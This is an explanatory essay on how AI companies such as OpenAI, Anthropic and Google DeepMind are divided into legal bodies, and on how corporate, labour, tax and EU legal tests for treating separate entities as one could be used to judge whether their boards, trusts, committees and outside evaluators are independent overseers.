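# When AI Company Subsidiaries, Foundations and Safety Boards Are Independent: Legal Tests and How the Main Structures Fare

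## How AI companies are divided into legal bodies, and what independence would mean

The organisations that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are each made up of several legal bodies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a business it controls. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a company, and a trust elects most of its directors. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Outside organisations also test these companies' models, and some have recently begun testing from inside the companies' own systems.

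The companies present some of these bodies, such as a board, a trust or a committee, as checks on the others, able to stop the business when it is about to do something profitable but dangerous. Lévesque (2026) compared the three companies in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concluded that all of them end up settling conflicts in favour of financial interest, despite starting from the thesis that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives. Whether the checks could work better depends partly on each body's legal form.

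### The legal forms

A corporation is a person in law, distinct from its owners and sister companies, a status lawyers call separate legal personality. It can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and if it goes bankrupt, its creditors ordinarily cannot reach its shareholders' own money. Anyone can create a corporation by filing a certificate and paying a small fee, even if it shares its staff, bank and building with an existing one. Separate incorporation is therefore very weak evidence of who makes a company's decisions.

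Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation's business and affairs. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 account of its own design, starts from the rule that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. The legal forms that AI companies use mostly change who holds those rights or what directors must weigh.

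A **subsidiary** is a company that a parent company controls, usually by owning all or most of its shares. The parent elects the subsidiary's directors, who owe their duties to the subsidiary and to the parent as its stockholder.

Ownership and control normally go together, but a company can separate them by issuing different classes of stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the 2025 restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. The Foundation still appoints all of the Group's directors through special voting rights. Anthropic has gone further, with two classes of stock that carry no claim on profits. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, one class lets the trust elect a majority of the board, and a single share of the other gives the seven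 co-founders' company 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters.

**Nonprofit parent.** A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money and hold shares in businesses, but it cannot distribute profits to insiders, and its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its charitable purpose. Directors commonly choose their own successors. Because there are no stockholders to sue a board that neglects the purpose, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, which is why the attorneys general of California and Delaware had so much influence over OpenAI's restructuring.

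OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a "capped-profit" subsidiary in 2019. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes how investors' returns were capped at 100 times their original investment, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit. In October 2025 the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no cap on returns.

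A **public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit company with stockholders, but the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

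It was unclear how a court would read that duty until July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a challenge to a financing deal that the board of MPower Financing, a PBC, had approved. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), the court held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not maximise stockholder value, and that they can and must balance it against other interests. The court also applied a statutory safe harbour, which protects directors whose balancing decisions are informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgement.

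So a PBC's directors may put safety ahead of profit without fear of losing a lawsuit over it, but nobody outside the company gains much power to make them do so. Under the same Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to a member of the public on the basis of that person's interest in the public benefit. In 2023, Anthropic gave this gap in accountability as its reason for adding a trust.

**Purpose trust.** In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, which leaves open who chooses the trustees and who can enforce the trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as the company's outside counsel, describe its rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose later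 ones. The company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust.

**Board committee.** A committee is a group of directors to whom the full board has delegated some of its work. A Delaware board may delegate almost all of its authority to a committee (Open Casebook, *DGCL Sec. 141*). But a committee is not a legal person, so it owns nothing, and its members owe the same duties as the other directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can require changes to safety procedures, up to halting a model's release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

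### The bodies and their claimed roles

Two other kinds of body are outside the companies. The first is evaluators, which test models and examine a developer's safety practices. Anthropic began giving one of them, the nonprofit METR, employee-like access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The second is a standards body, which is still being planned. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have not yet said what enforcement powers it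 would have.

| Body | Legal form | What it supposedly checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent | OpenAI Group as a whole, by appointing and replacing its directors |
| Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the Foundation's board | Safety and security practices across OpenAI, including model releases |
| OpenAI's former capped-profit arm (2019–2025) | For-profit subsidiary of the nonprofit | Investors' returns, through the cap |
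| Google DeepMind | AI laboratory inside Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation | Nothing above it; it has a public-minded mission but no overseeing role |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Delaware purpose trust | How Anthropic balances profit against its mission, by electing most of the board |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Separate organisations, some of them nonprofits | Developers' claims about the risks of their models |
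| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Industry self-regulatory body | Testing before release, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors |

A body's legal form is a poor guide to how much of a check it provides. The SSC can stop a product launch even though it has no legal personality. The capped-profit arm was a legal entity but oversaw nobody, and its cap only limited investors' returns.

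### Separation, control and independence

Discussions of these structures often confuse separation, control and independence. Separation is the degree to which two bodies have their own people, money and premises and make their own decisions. Control is the legal power to direct a body, usually by appointing and removing its directors. Independence is an overseer's ability to reach and act on a judgement that the company it oversees would dislike.

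Suppose a ferry company sets up a safety committee with its own office, engineers and budget. The engineers find cracks in a ship's hull and write a report. The managers ignore it because no rule obliges them to act, so the committee is fully separate but useless. Now suppose that a charity owns all the ferry company's shares and could dismiss its board immediately. The charity has complete control, but its own board consists of the ferry company's chief executive, its head of finance and three of its managers. It isn't independent, because the order to keep the ship in port would have to come from the people who scheduled the sailing and whose bonuses depend on it.

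Each overseer had half of what independence requires. The engineers could reach an unwelcome judgement but had no means of acting on it, while the charity had the means but would probably never reach that judgement. An overseer can act without having control, though. If the engineers had a right to publish their report, the passengers might act on it. Outside evaluators rely on something like this, since they can't appoint or command anyone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that evaluations inside AI companies may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

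An ability is hard to observe directly, so working definitions of independence tend to list ties that an overseer should not have. Anthropic's list for evaluators includes holding equity in the company and depending on it financially or operationally. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, has a longer list. It says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report. Such lists are useful because an outsider can verify most of the items, but they are indirect evidence, since an overseer's ties do not determine whether it will resist pressure from the company.

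### The usual question, reversed

Courts have long had to decide whether bodies that are separate on paper are separate in fact, but usually in a different context, where a subsidiary cannot pay its debts or has injured someone, and the creditor or injured person sues the parent. The plaintiff argues that the subsidiary never made its own decisions because the parent's executives ran it and moved its money as they liked, and the parent denies this. If the court agrees with the plaintiff, it may disregard the separation and make the parent pay, which lawyers call veil piercing. Courts consider factors such as shared managers and mingled funds, and American labour law has a similar list for deciding whether two companies are really one employer.

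OpenAI's structure is meant to let the parent, the OpenAI Foundation, control the business. The Foundation describes itself as a "separate nonprofit organization" and, in the same sentence, says it maintains control of OpenAI Group. Leaving the business entirely alone would look good in a veil-piercing case, but the Foundation would then be failing at its job.

The concern is that the people who manage the business, or who stand to gain from it, have come to run the body above it. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the Group's board, and Sam Altman, the Group's chief executive, sat on both. OpenAI says sharing directors avoids fragmented governance. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law who spoke to Stokel-Walker, thought the final settlement better than earlier proposals but said that for such directors "it's hard not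 to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The concern stems partly from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board exercised its legal right to dismiss Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and within four days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

Anthropic's trust raises a similar concern, although it is not a parent in the ordinary sense. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees consult it when they pick new ones, as Anthropic said in July 2026 when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

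The reversal limits how far the courts' methods can help. Their factors can show that two bodies overlap, but they were not designed to show which one runs the other. The number of shared directors, for example, is the same whether the parent runs the subsidiary or the subsidiary runs the parent.

### Four views and three questions

There are roughly four views on what would make an overseer of an AI company independent. Some people hold that written powers and duties are enough if someone can enforce them. Others hold that bodies with the same people and money are one enterprise, whatever their documents provide. A third view, which Anthropic's trust puts into practice, is that overseers may work closely with a company as long as they have no financial stake in it. The most sceptical view is that only bodies outside the company count as independent.

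Much of the disagreement is about three questions on which there is at least some evidence. Can one person serve both the overseer and the company and still judge the company harshly? Does being paid by the company change an overseer's judgement, even when the pay is a fixed fee rather than a share of the profits? And do overseers use their powers when doing so has bad consequences for them, as it did for OpenAI's board in 2023?

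## Legal tests for treating separate bodies as one

Courts, labour boards and tax authorities have no general rule for when two legally separate bodies count as one. They have developed several tests, each for a particular kind of dispute, such as who pays a bankrupt company's creditors, who cleans up after a chemical plant or who should have warned workers that a factory was closing. Most of the tests use similar factors, including ownership, shared managers and mixed funds. They differ in how far the two bodies must have merged and in whether anybody must have done something wrong, so the same two companies can count as one body under one test and two under another.

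### Veil piercing

Veil piercing is the hardest test for plaintiffs to satisfy. A plaintiff must usually show that the company and its owner had a unity of interest, meaning that the company had no real existence of its own, and that respecting their separation would allow a fraud or an injustice. Chief Judge Becker of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, noted in *Pearson v. Component Technology Corporation* (2001) that only some states explicitly require the second showing, of fraud or unfairness.

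Courts judge unity of interest from a list of factors, and the Third Circuit's list is fairly typical. Half of its factors concern money: whether the owner gave the company far too little capital, whether the company was insolvent, whether it failed to pay dividends, and whether the dominant stockholder siphoned funds out of it. The other factors concern whether anyone ran it as a company. Courts look at whether it kept records, whether it observed formalities such as board meetings, whether its officers and directors did their jobs, and whether it was a façade for the owner's business.

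According to Becker, plaintiffs who want to pierce the corporate veil essentially have to show that the two companies functioned as one in all aspects of the business. Courts have refused to pierce it even where a subsidiary traded under its parent's name and relied on the parent for administrative support.

Labour law has its own version of the test for deciding whether a union contract signed by one firm also binds another. *Board of Trustees v. Humbert*, a 2019 Sixth Circuit decision available on FindLaw, concerned a pipefitting firm that had signed such a contract and a heating and air-conditioning firm that had not. The two had similar names, used their accountants' mailing address and worked on the same jobs a few times a year. The accountants ran both payrolls, paid the union with a single cheque and briefly kept both firms' money in one bank account. The court still treated the firms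 as separate because it did not find "pervasive intermingling" of their funds and operations. They had different owners, equipment, employees and supervisors, kept separate books and never lent each other money. Shared back-office services are therefore weak evidence that two firms are one, even when the sharing confuses outsiders.

Delaware is stricter than most states. Its Court of Chancery considers much the same factors but requires that the fraud or injustice lie in the use of the corporate form itself. An unpaid debt is not enough, since every creditor's suit involves one. In *Wallace v. Wood* (1999) the court wrote that the company must effectively be a sham that exists "for no other purpose than as a vehicle for fraud". Some claims still go forward. In *Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies* (2021) the court allowed one because the plaintiffs alleged that a parent had diverted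 money around a subsidiary to keep the subsidiary from paying a judgment.

Even outside Delaware, proof of domination often fails to win the case. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), an early count of such cases, covered about 1,600 American decisions up to 1985, and courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them. In 551 cases the court found that the owner dominated and controlled the company, and it pierced the veil in 314 of those, or about 57%. In the other 237, it did not hold the owner liable. These figures are old and come only from disputes that reached a written decision, so they are a poor guide to the odds in a new case. A larger count, Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010), covered 2,908 cases and found an overall rate of about 49%.

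A court that finds two companies to be alter egos usually makes one pay the other's debts, but if one is bankrupt, it can also consolidate them. In June 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld such an order for No Rust Rebar and its alter egos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eleventh Circuit Backs Bankruptcy Alter Ego Entity Consolidation* (2026).

### Shared officers and *United States v. Bestfoods*

The leading American case on people who work for both parent and subsidiary concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, which later renamed itself Bestfoods, bought the business in 1965 through a new, wholly owned subsidiary. CPC kept the old managers and gave several of them positions at the parent as well. The plant had been polluting the soil and groundwater for years and continued to. In 1989 the federal government sued to recover clean-up costs of tens of millions of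 dollars. The subsidiary was defunct by then, and the federal clean-up statute makes operators pay, so the question was whether CPC had "operated" the plant.

The trial judge held that it had, largely because CPC had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC officials. In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court called it "entirely appropriate" for a parent's directors to serve on a subsidiary's board. They "change hats", and courts presume that they are wearing the subsidiary's hat when they act for the subsidiary. The presumption is strongest for normal corporate behaviour and weakens as an act comes closer to plainly harming the subsidiary and benefiting the parent.

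The Court also held that a parent that runs a subsidiary's plant itself is directly liable for what it did there, without any need to pierce the veil. *US v Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) lists the three situations that the Court recognised. The parent may operate the plant in place of its subsidiary or alongside it. An officer of both companies may depart so far from normal practice that he is serving the parent rather than the subsidiary. Or someone with "no hat to wear but the parent's hat" may manage activities at the plant.

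That last description seemed to fit G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs. He held no post at the subsidiary, yet he issued directives about how it should respond to regulators. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at his role. It also said that a parent may monitor the subsidiary's performance, supervise its finances and capital budget, and set general policies without becoming an operator.

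CPC's greatest legal exposure thus came from the official who had involved himself in the toxic waste problem. The Court's list of permitted activities allows a parent company plenty of oversight, but the parent's lawyers may well advise it to stay out of the details.

The presumption that people with jobs at both a parent and its subsidiary "change hats" between them determines who has the burden of proof. The Court cited no evidence on whether such people actually switch loyalties. It needed none, because without a rule like this the many parents that put their own people on subsidiaries' boards would face liability for doing so. Whether a particular director is independent is a separate legal question with its own tests.

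### The single-employer test

The single-employer test, also called the integrated-enterprise test, comes from American labour law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radio Union v. Broadcast Serv* (1965). WSIM, an Alabama radio station, had asked a state court to stop a union from picketing. The union argued that the dispute belonged to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for such matters. The Board took cases only from radio stations with receipts of at least $100,000 a year. WSIM's receipts were lower, but Charles Holt owned and operated it as part of a group of stations whose combined receipts exceeded the threshold. The Court held that the Board could treat nominally separate businesses as one employer, found that the Holt stations met all of the Board's criteria for doing so, and ruled that the state court had no jurisdiction.

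The opinion lists four factors: interrelation of operations, common management, centralised control of labour relations, and common ownership. It does not define them, and later courts worked out what they mean.

Interrelation of operations concerns how the companies run day to day. The Sixth Circuit's version, quoted in Church Law & Tax's *The "Single Employer" Doctrine*, covers common offices, common record keeping, and shared bank accounts and equipment. Courts also look for employees who move between the companies. T.P., a company in a First Circuit (1983) case about a Maine paper mill, is an extreme example. It shared a headquarters with its affiliate Penntech but had no separate space there, no furniture and no employees.

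To assess common management, courts look for people who hold senior posts at both companies, or managers who have repeatedly transferred from one to the other. Courts usually give the most weight to centralised control of labour relations, meaning who hires, fires and sets the terms of work. In discrimination cases, the Fifth Circuit has narrowed this factor to the question of who made the final employment decisions about the person suing.

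Common ownership or financial control generally counts least, because almost every parent owns its subsidiary. In a suit against the drug wholesaler FoxMeyer and its parent, reported by FindLaw, the trial court found common ownership and some common management. It still treated the companies as separate employers because there was no evidence that the parent took part in the subsidiaries' daily operations or labour relations.

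No single factor decides the single-employer test, and plaintiffs don't have to prove fraud. In *Smith v. Jones Warehouse, Inc* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected an employer's argument that a court could combine two companies only if their separate existence was a sham. Becker considers the test clearly easier on plaintiffs than veil piercing, because it leaves out matters such as unpaid dividends that have little to do with how a company treats its workers. Crandley notes in a law review article that courts have since extended the test to the full range of federal employment discrimination statutes. Many of those laws apply only to employers above a certain size, so plaintiffs use the test to add a parent's employees to a subsidiary's.

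A worker at a church-affiliated retirement home in Kentucky asked a federal district court to count the church's staff along with the home's, because the discrimination law he relied on applied only to employers with at least fifteen employees and the home had no more than six. According to Church Law & Tax, every member of the home's board attended the church, and under the home's bylaws the church's pastor chaired the board. But the pastor had only one of eleven votes, and there was no evidence that the board needed the church's approval for anything. The home also had its own offices, records, bank accounts and equipment, and an outside company managed it from day to day. The court ruled in 2009 that the home and the church were separate employers.

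The court was looking for evidence that the church actually made the home's decisions, and a shared outlook is not such evidence. The worker might still seem to have had a point, since a board made up entirely of church members would be unlikely to defy the church, but the court did not need to consider that. An assessment of an overseer does have to consider shared outlook, because people who think as a company does may never want to overrule the company.

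Labour law also recognises joint employers, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee distinguished from a single employer. Joint employers are separate companies that both have enough control over a worker to count as that person's employer. Two bodies can therefore share control over one matter without being treated as a single body.

### The WARN Act factors

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant. A company that closes a plant is often insolvent, so its former workers tend to sue whoever owned or controlled the company. The Department of Labor's regulation lists five factors for deciding whether a parent and subsidiary count as one employer: common ownership, common directors or officers, de facto control (control in practice, whatever the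 documents say), personnel policies from a common source, and dependency of operations.

*Pearson* is the Third Circuit's main decision on how to apply them. In 1989 General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital, lent $25 million to finance the takeover of CompTech, a plastics manufacturer. By 1991 CompTech was in default, and GE Capital used its rights under the loan to install new directors. It also hired a chief executive, wrote off $20 million of debt and kept the company going for three more years, during which CompTech needed GE Capital's permission for mergers, large purchases and any salary above $100,000. In 1994 the chief executive wrote, "I am prepared to do whatever G.E. wants relative to CompTech." GE Capital decided that he was neglecting day-to-day operations and replaced him. That autumn it refused to lend more and drew up plans for a liquidation, and CompTech closed the plant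 in October without the required notice.

The workers lost. Becker found that only common ownership favoured them, because GE Capital had arguably remained the true owner of shares it had placed in the executives' names. Nobody had been an officer or director of both companies, and CompTech's personnel managers took no direction from GE Capital. CompTech could not have survived without GE Capital's loans, but the court did not count this as dependency of operations, because the loans were on ordinary commercial terms and the companies did not share administration, staff or equipment.

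De facto control was the hardest factor. Every parent controls its subsidiary through its shares, so the regulation could be read as making every parent liable. Becker limited the factor to cases in which the parent made the particular decision that the lawsuit is about. If the parent's intervention is striking enough, this factor might justify liability without the others. GE Capital came close to this kind of control. Its internal documents referred to a decision to "liquidate the company", which sounds like an employer's decision to close a plant. But CompTech had already been considering closure, had taken legal advice about its duties and had asked Citibank for money. The court concluded that CompTech was still acting for itself, but admitted that the distinction was a fine one.

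Becker also declined to follow the trial court in asking whether GE Capital had behaved as lenders typically do. He pointed out that typical behaviour changes in response to the rules courts make, so lenders would learn what counted as typical and arrange their contracts to match.

### One case under two tests

Courts sometimes apply several tests to the same companies and get different answers. Becker describes a 1992 decision, *Midwest Fasteners*, in which a New Jersey federal court found a group of companies separate under veil piercing but a single employer under both the labour-law test and the WARN Act factors. The court followed the labour tests, reasoning that the WARN Act was meant to protect workers.

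A recent dispute between a union's benefit funds and a family of floor-coating contractors in Minnesota shows where such differences come from. *Cement Masons, Plasterers and Shophands Service Corporation v. Quality Coatings, LLC*, an early ruling in the case by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, sets out the history. Timothy Maciej and his brother owned Quality Cleaning, a non-union company. Some large projects required union labour, so in 2013 the family set up a second company, Quality Coatings, owned by Timothy's wife, Alisa. She signed an agreement with the union in 2014. Quality Coatings was to bid for union jobs and Quality Cleaning for the rest. The benefit funds' collection agency sued in 2022, arguing that the two companies were really one and owed contributions on more of the work.

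The judge found further facts at trial, which the law firm Buchalter summarises in *Cement Masons, Plasterers and Shophands Service Corp. v. Quality Coatings, LLC* (2026). Quality Coatings had no employees or equipment of its own. Quality Cleaning supplied its labour and covered its payroll and operating costs, and the two companies shared premises. The same people directed daily work, assigned employees to projects and handled payroll for both.

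Quality Cleaning and Quality Coatings would almost certainly count as one employer under the single-employer test, although the court did not apply it. Their operations were thoroughly interrelated, they shared management, and the same people controlled pay and assignments at both. Ownership is the weakest factor, because the shares belonged to different members of the family, but Quality Coatings' reliance on Quality Cleaning's money would probably show common financial control, which the test accepts instead.

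The court applied the Eighth Circuit's two-part alter ego test. The controlled company must have independent existence "in form only", and someone must have used it as a subterfuge to defeat public convenience, justify a wrong or commit a fraud. The facts above establish the first element. For the second, the funds' collection agency needed evidence of the structure's purpose, which was disputed. The family maintained that a union official had suggested the second company, which the agency denied. Partly because of this dispute, the court had earlier refused to decide the claim without a trial. At trial the judge found that the family had consistently paid overtime on union jobs through the non-union company, at lower rates and without benefit contributions. This was a subterfuge that met the second element, so the companies were alter egos.

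The two tests agree on these facts only because of the overtime. If the family had paid every hour at the union rate and the official had in fact proposed the arrangement, the single-employer test would still give the same answer, because the premises, equipment, workers and managers would be the same. But the alter-ego claim would fail, because running a union and a non-union company side by side is not inherently illegal.

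An overseer can also lack independence even if no one meant to deceive. A company may set up a safety board in good faith, staff it with its own executives because they understand the technology, and end up with a board that never overrules it. The single-employer test does not depend on motive, so it is a better starting point than veil piercing for judging overseers.

### Tax law and charities' subsidiaries

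American tax law strongly presumes that a corporation is separate from its owners. In *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), a Florida landowner had set up a corporation to hold land as security for a debt, and the corporation later argued that its profits from selling the land were really his. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a corporation that has a business purpose, or that carries on business after its formation, is a separate taxpayer even if one person owns and controls it completely.

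The rule matters to charities that own businesses because a charity can lose its tax exemption if business unrelated to its purpose becomes too large a part of its activities. Charities often put such business in a taxable subsidiary, but this works only if the subsidiary's activities do not count as the charity's own. In internal memoranda of 1985 and 1987, lawyers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wrote that a subsidiary's activities ordinarily would not count as the charity's unless clear and convincing evidence showed that the subsidiary was merely an arm, agent or integral part of the charity. Owning the stock and appointing the board are not enough to show this. Under the 1987 memorandum, the result does not automatically change when the subsidiary's whole board consists of the charity's own directors, officers or employees. The risk is greater if the charity takes part in the subsidiary's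 day-to-day management. The memoranda are not binding precedent, but they show how the IRS has approached the question.

As in *Bestfoods*, a parent is in a safer legal position if it limits its involvement in the subsidiary's operations. A charity can appoint the subsidiary's directors, set policy and refuse permission for particular steps without the subsidiary being treated as part of the charity, but it has a tax reason to avoid running the business.

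### The single economic unit in EU law

European Union competition law begins from the opposite presumption. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), subsidiaries of a Dutch chemicals group had joined a cartel in choline chloride, an animal-feed additive, and the European Commission held the parent company liable for the fine as well. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision, reasoning that a parent and subsidiary are a single economic unit when the subsidiary does not decide its own conduct on the market but carries out the parent's instructions in all material respects. If the parent owns all the shares, the court presumes that it has and uses decisive influence over the subsidiary. The parent can rebut this presumption by proving that the subsidiary acted independently, but the Commission does not have to show that the parent knew about the cartel.

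The presumption can also apply to a body that holds all of a company's voting rights but not all of its shares. In 2021 the court applied it to Goldman Sachs, which had been in that position for a time with the cable maker Prysmian.

American competition law also treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one, which can protect them from a claim. Chief Justice Burger's opinion in *Copperweld* (1984) held that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade, does not cover their coordinated behaviour because a company cannot conspire with itself. *Akzo* starts from much the same view of corporate groups, but there the parent has to share a fine.

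### What carries over to an overseer

All of these tests allocate liability or decide whether a rule applies. A court's finding that two bodies are separate means that one is not liable for what the other did, but it does not show that either supervises the other well. In *Pearson*, the court had no reason to consider how well GE Capital supervised CompTech.

The tests also require something close to complete fusion, and an overseer can lose its independence long before that. If a safety board had its own office and bank account and kept careful minutes, a court would be very unlikely to pierce the veil between it and the company, even if the company's executives filled every seat on the board.

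However, the cases suggest that an overseer can be powerful and still legally separate. GE Capital could replace CompTech's chief executive and veto its mergers, yet the two were still treated as separate companies. Approving or refusing CompTech's requests did not make GE Capital responsible for CompTech's operations either. An overseer may need little more power than that, because a safety committee that can refuse permission to release a model has a strong check on the company without running any of its research.

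The most useful idea in the case law is to examine one decision at a time. The Fifth Circuit's question about who made the final employment decisions, Becker's reading of de facto control and the Supreme Court's focus on who ran the Muskegon plant all concern a particular act rather than the general relationship between two companies. The same approach works for an overseer. For a given model release, one can try to find out who decided, who wrote the recommendation, and whether the overseer had the information and time to decide differently. If the company's own staff wrote the recommendation and the overseer approved it without reading it, the company made the decision.

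| Factor | In a liability case | When judging an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the disputed decision | Sometimes enough for liability without the other factors | Carries over, and is probably the best single guide |
| Shared directors and officers | Normal; courts presume they act for whichever company they are serving | Carries over, but without the presumption |
| Shared staff, offices and records | Evidence of a single operation | Shared staff matter if the overseer relies on them for information; a shared building matters much less |
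| Directors who do not function | Evidence of a façade | Carries over: an overseer that rarely meets or never questions anything is not a check |
| Dealings on ordinary commercial terms | Evidence of separateness | Carries over, especially to evaluators that sell services to the company |
| Financial dependence | Little weight if the terms are ordinary | Much more weight, since a company may stop paying after an unwelcome finding |
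| Thin capital | The owner left too little money for creditors | Changes meaning: whether the overseer can pay for its own experts, lawyers and tests |
| Common ownership | Little weight in US labour law; a presumption of influence in the EU | Depends on direction: an overseer that owns the company gains power over it |
| Unpaid dividends | Minor evidence for veil piercing | Does not carry over |
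| Fraud or injustice | Usually necessary for veil piercing | Does not carry over |

Thin capital is the factor that changes most when applied to a board committee. Courts consider it because a company with no money cannot pay the people it injures. A board committee has no creditors and owns nothing, so by the usual standard it would always look undercapitalised, whether or not it was independent. Its budget still matters, because if the committee has to ask management for money to hire an outside expert, management can refuse, or at least learns what the committee is worried about.

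Labour law suggests that the factors in these tests can be useful even for a body with no legal personality, such as a committee. In a case that Syfert summarises, a union on strike at a corporation's television and radio division picketed a newspaper run by the same corporation. The law restricts picketing of employers who are not party to a dispute, so the court had to decide whether two divisions of one corporation could be separate persons. It held that they could if they were autonomous in fact, and considered how each handled its labour relations, finances and management. The same kinds of evidence would help show whether a committee or an internal laboratory is more autonomous than its legal form suggests.

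Becker's warning about typical behaviour applies here too. Once outsiders publish a list of factors for judging overseers, AI companies will have a reason to satisfy the easiest items, such as a separate office or website, or a few directors who sit on only one board. Evidence about who made particular decisions is harder to arrange in advance, but also harder for outsiders to get. The plaintiffs in *Pearson* and *Quality Coatings* could use the courts' powers to obtain internal memoranda and payroll records, but people assessing an AI company's overseer usually can't.

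## The view that written powers and duties are enough: the OpenAI Foundation

On one view, an AI company's overseer is independent if law and contract give it the final decision, require its members to use that power for its mission, and allow somebody to go to court if they don't. People outside the company rarely learn who made a particular decision, but they can often read the documents that set out who has power over whom. The members' friendships and other jobs matter much less on this view, because nobody can measure their effect, while a judge can read and enforce a charter.

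The fullest statement of this case is OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's outside lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They wrote that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the business's directors, could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and could refuse major changes such as a sale. They also wrote that the business would share the nonprofit's mission. They cited Mozilla as a precedent because a foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser and signs deals with firms such as Google. They added that Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI's business, had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

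Both attorneys general eventually accepted a version of this argument. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, welcomed a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had obtained concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and would not oppose the plan in court.

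This view has an advantage over the alternatives because written powers outlast the people who hold them. An overseer that is independent only because its members are brave may lose that independence when they retire, but a veto passes to their successors.

### From the 2015 nonprofit to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation*, filed in Delaware in December 2015, created a corporation without stock. The founders expected donations to pay for the research. By 2018 the board had concluded that donations would not be enough, mainly because of the cost of computing power. According to OpenAI, GPT-3 (2020) took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 (2018).

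The board's solution was the capped-profit arm of 2019, which the nonprofit controlled tightly. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers and advocates that includes a former OpenAI employee, described the arrangement in a letter to the two attorneys general. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to manage the business. The business's operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit's board could therefore run the business itself, while most parent companies can only choose the directors who run it.

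In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. The business would become a PBC and run its own operations, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's lawyers later explained that many investors had declined to invest in the existing structure, and that those who did invest had required it to change soon.

Jennings had opened a review that October, at the first news of a conversion. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to intervene. On 5 May OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In their letter ten days later, the lawyers treated the petitioners' fear that the nonprofit would lose control as a misconception, although it fairly described the plan OpenAI had announced in December. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the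 reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also credits its own deliberation and its talks with civic leaders.

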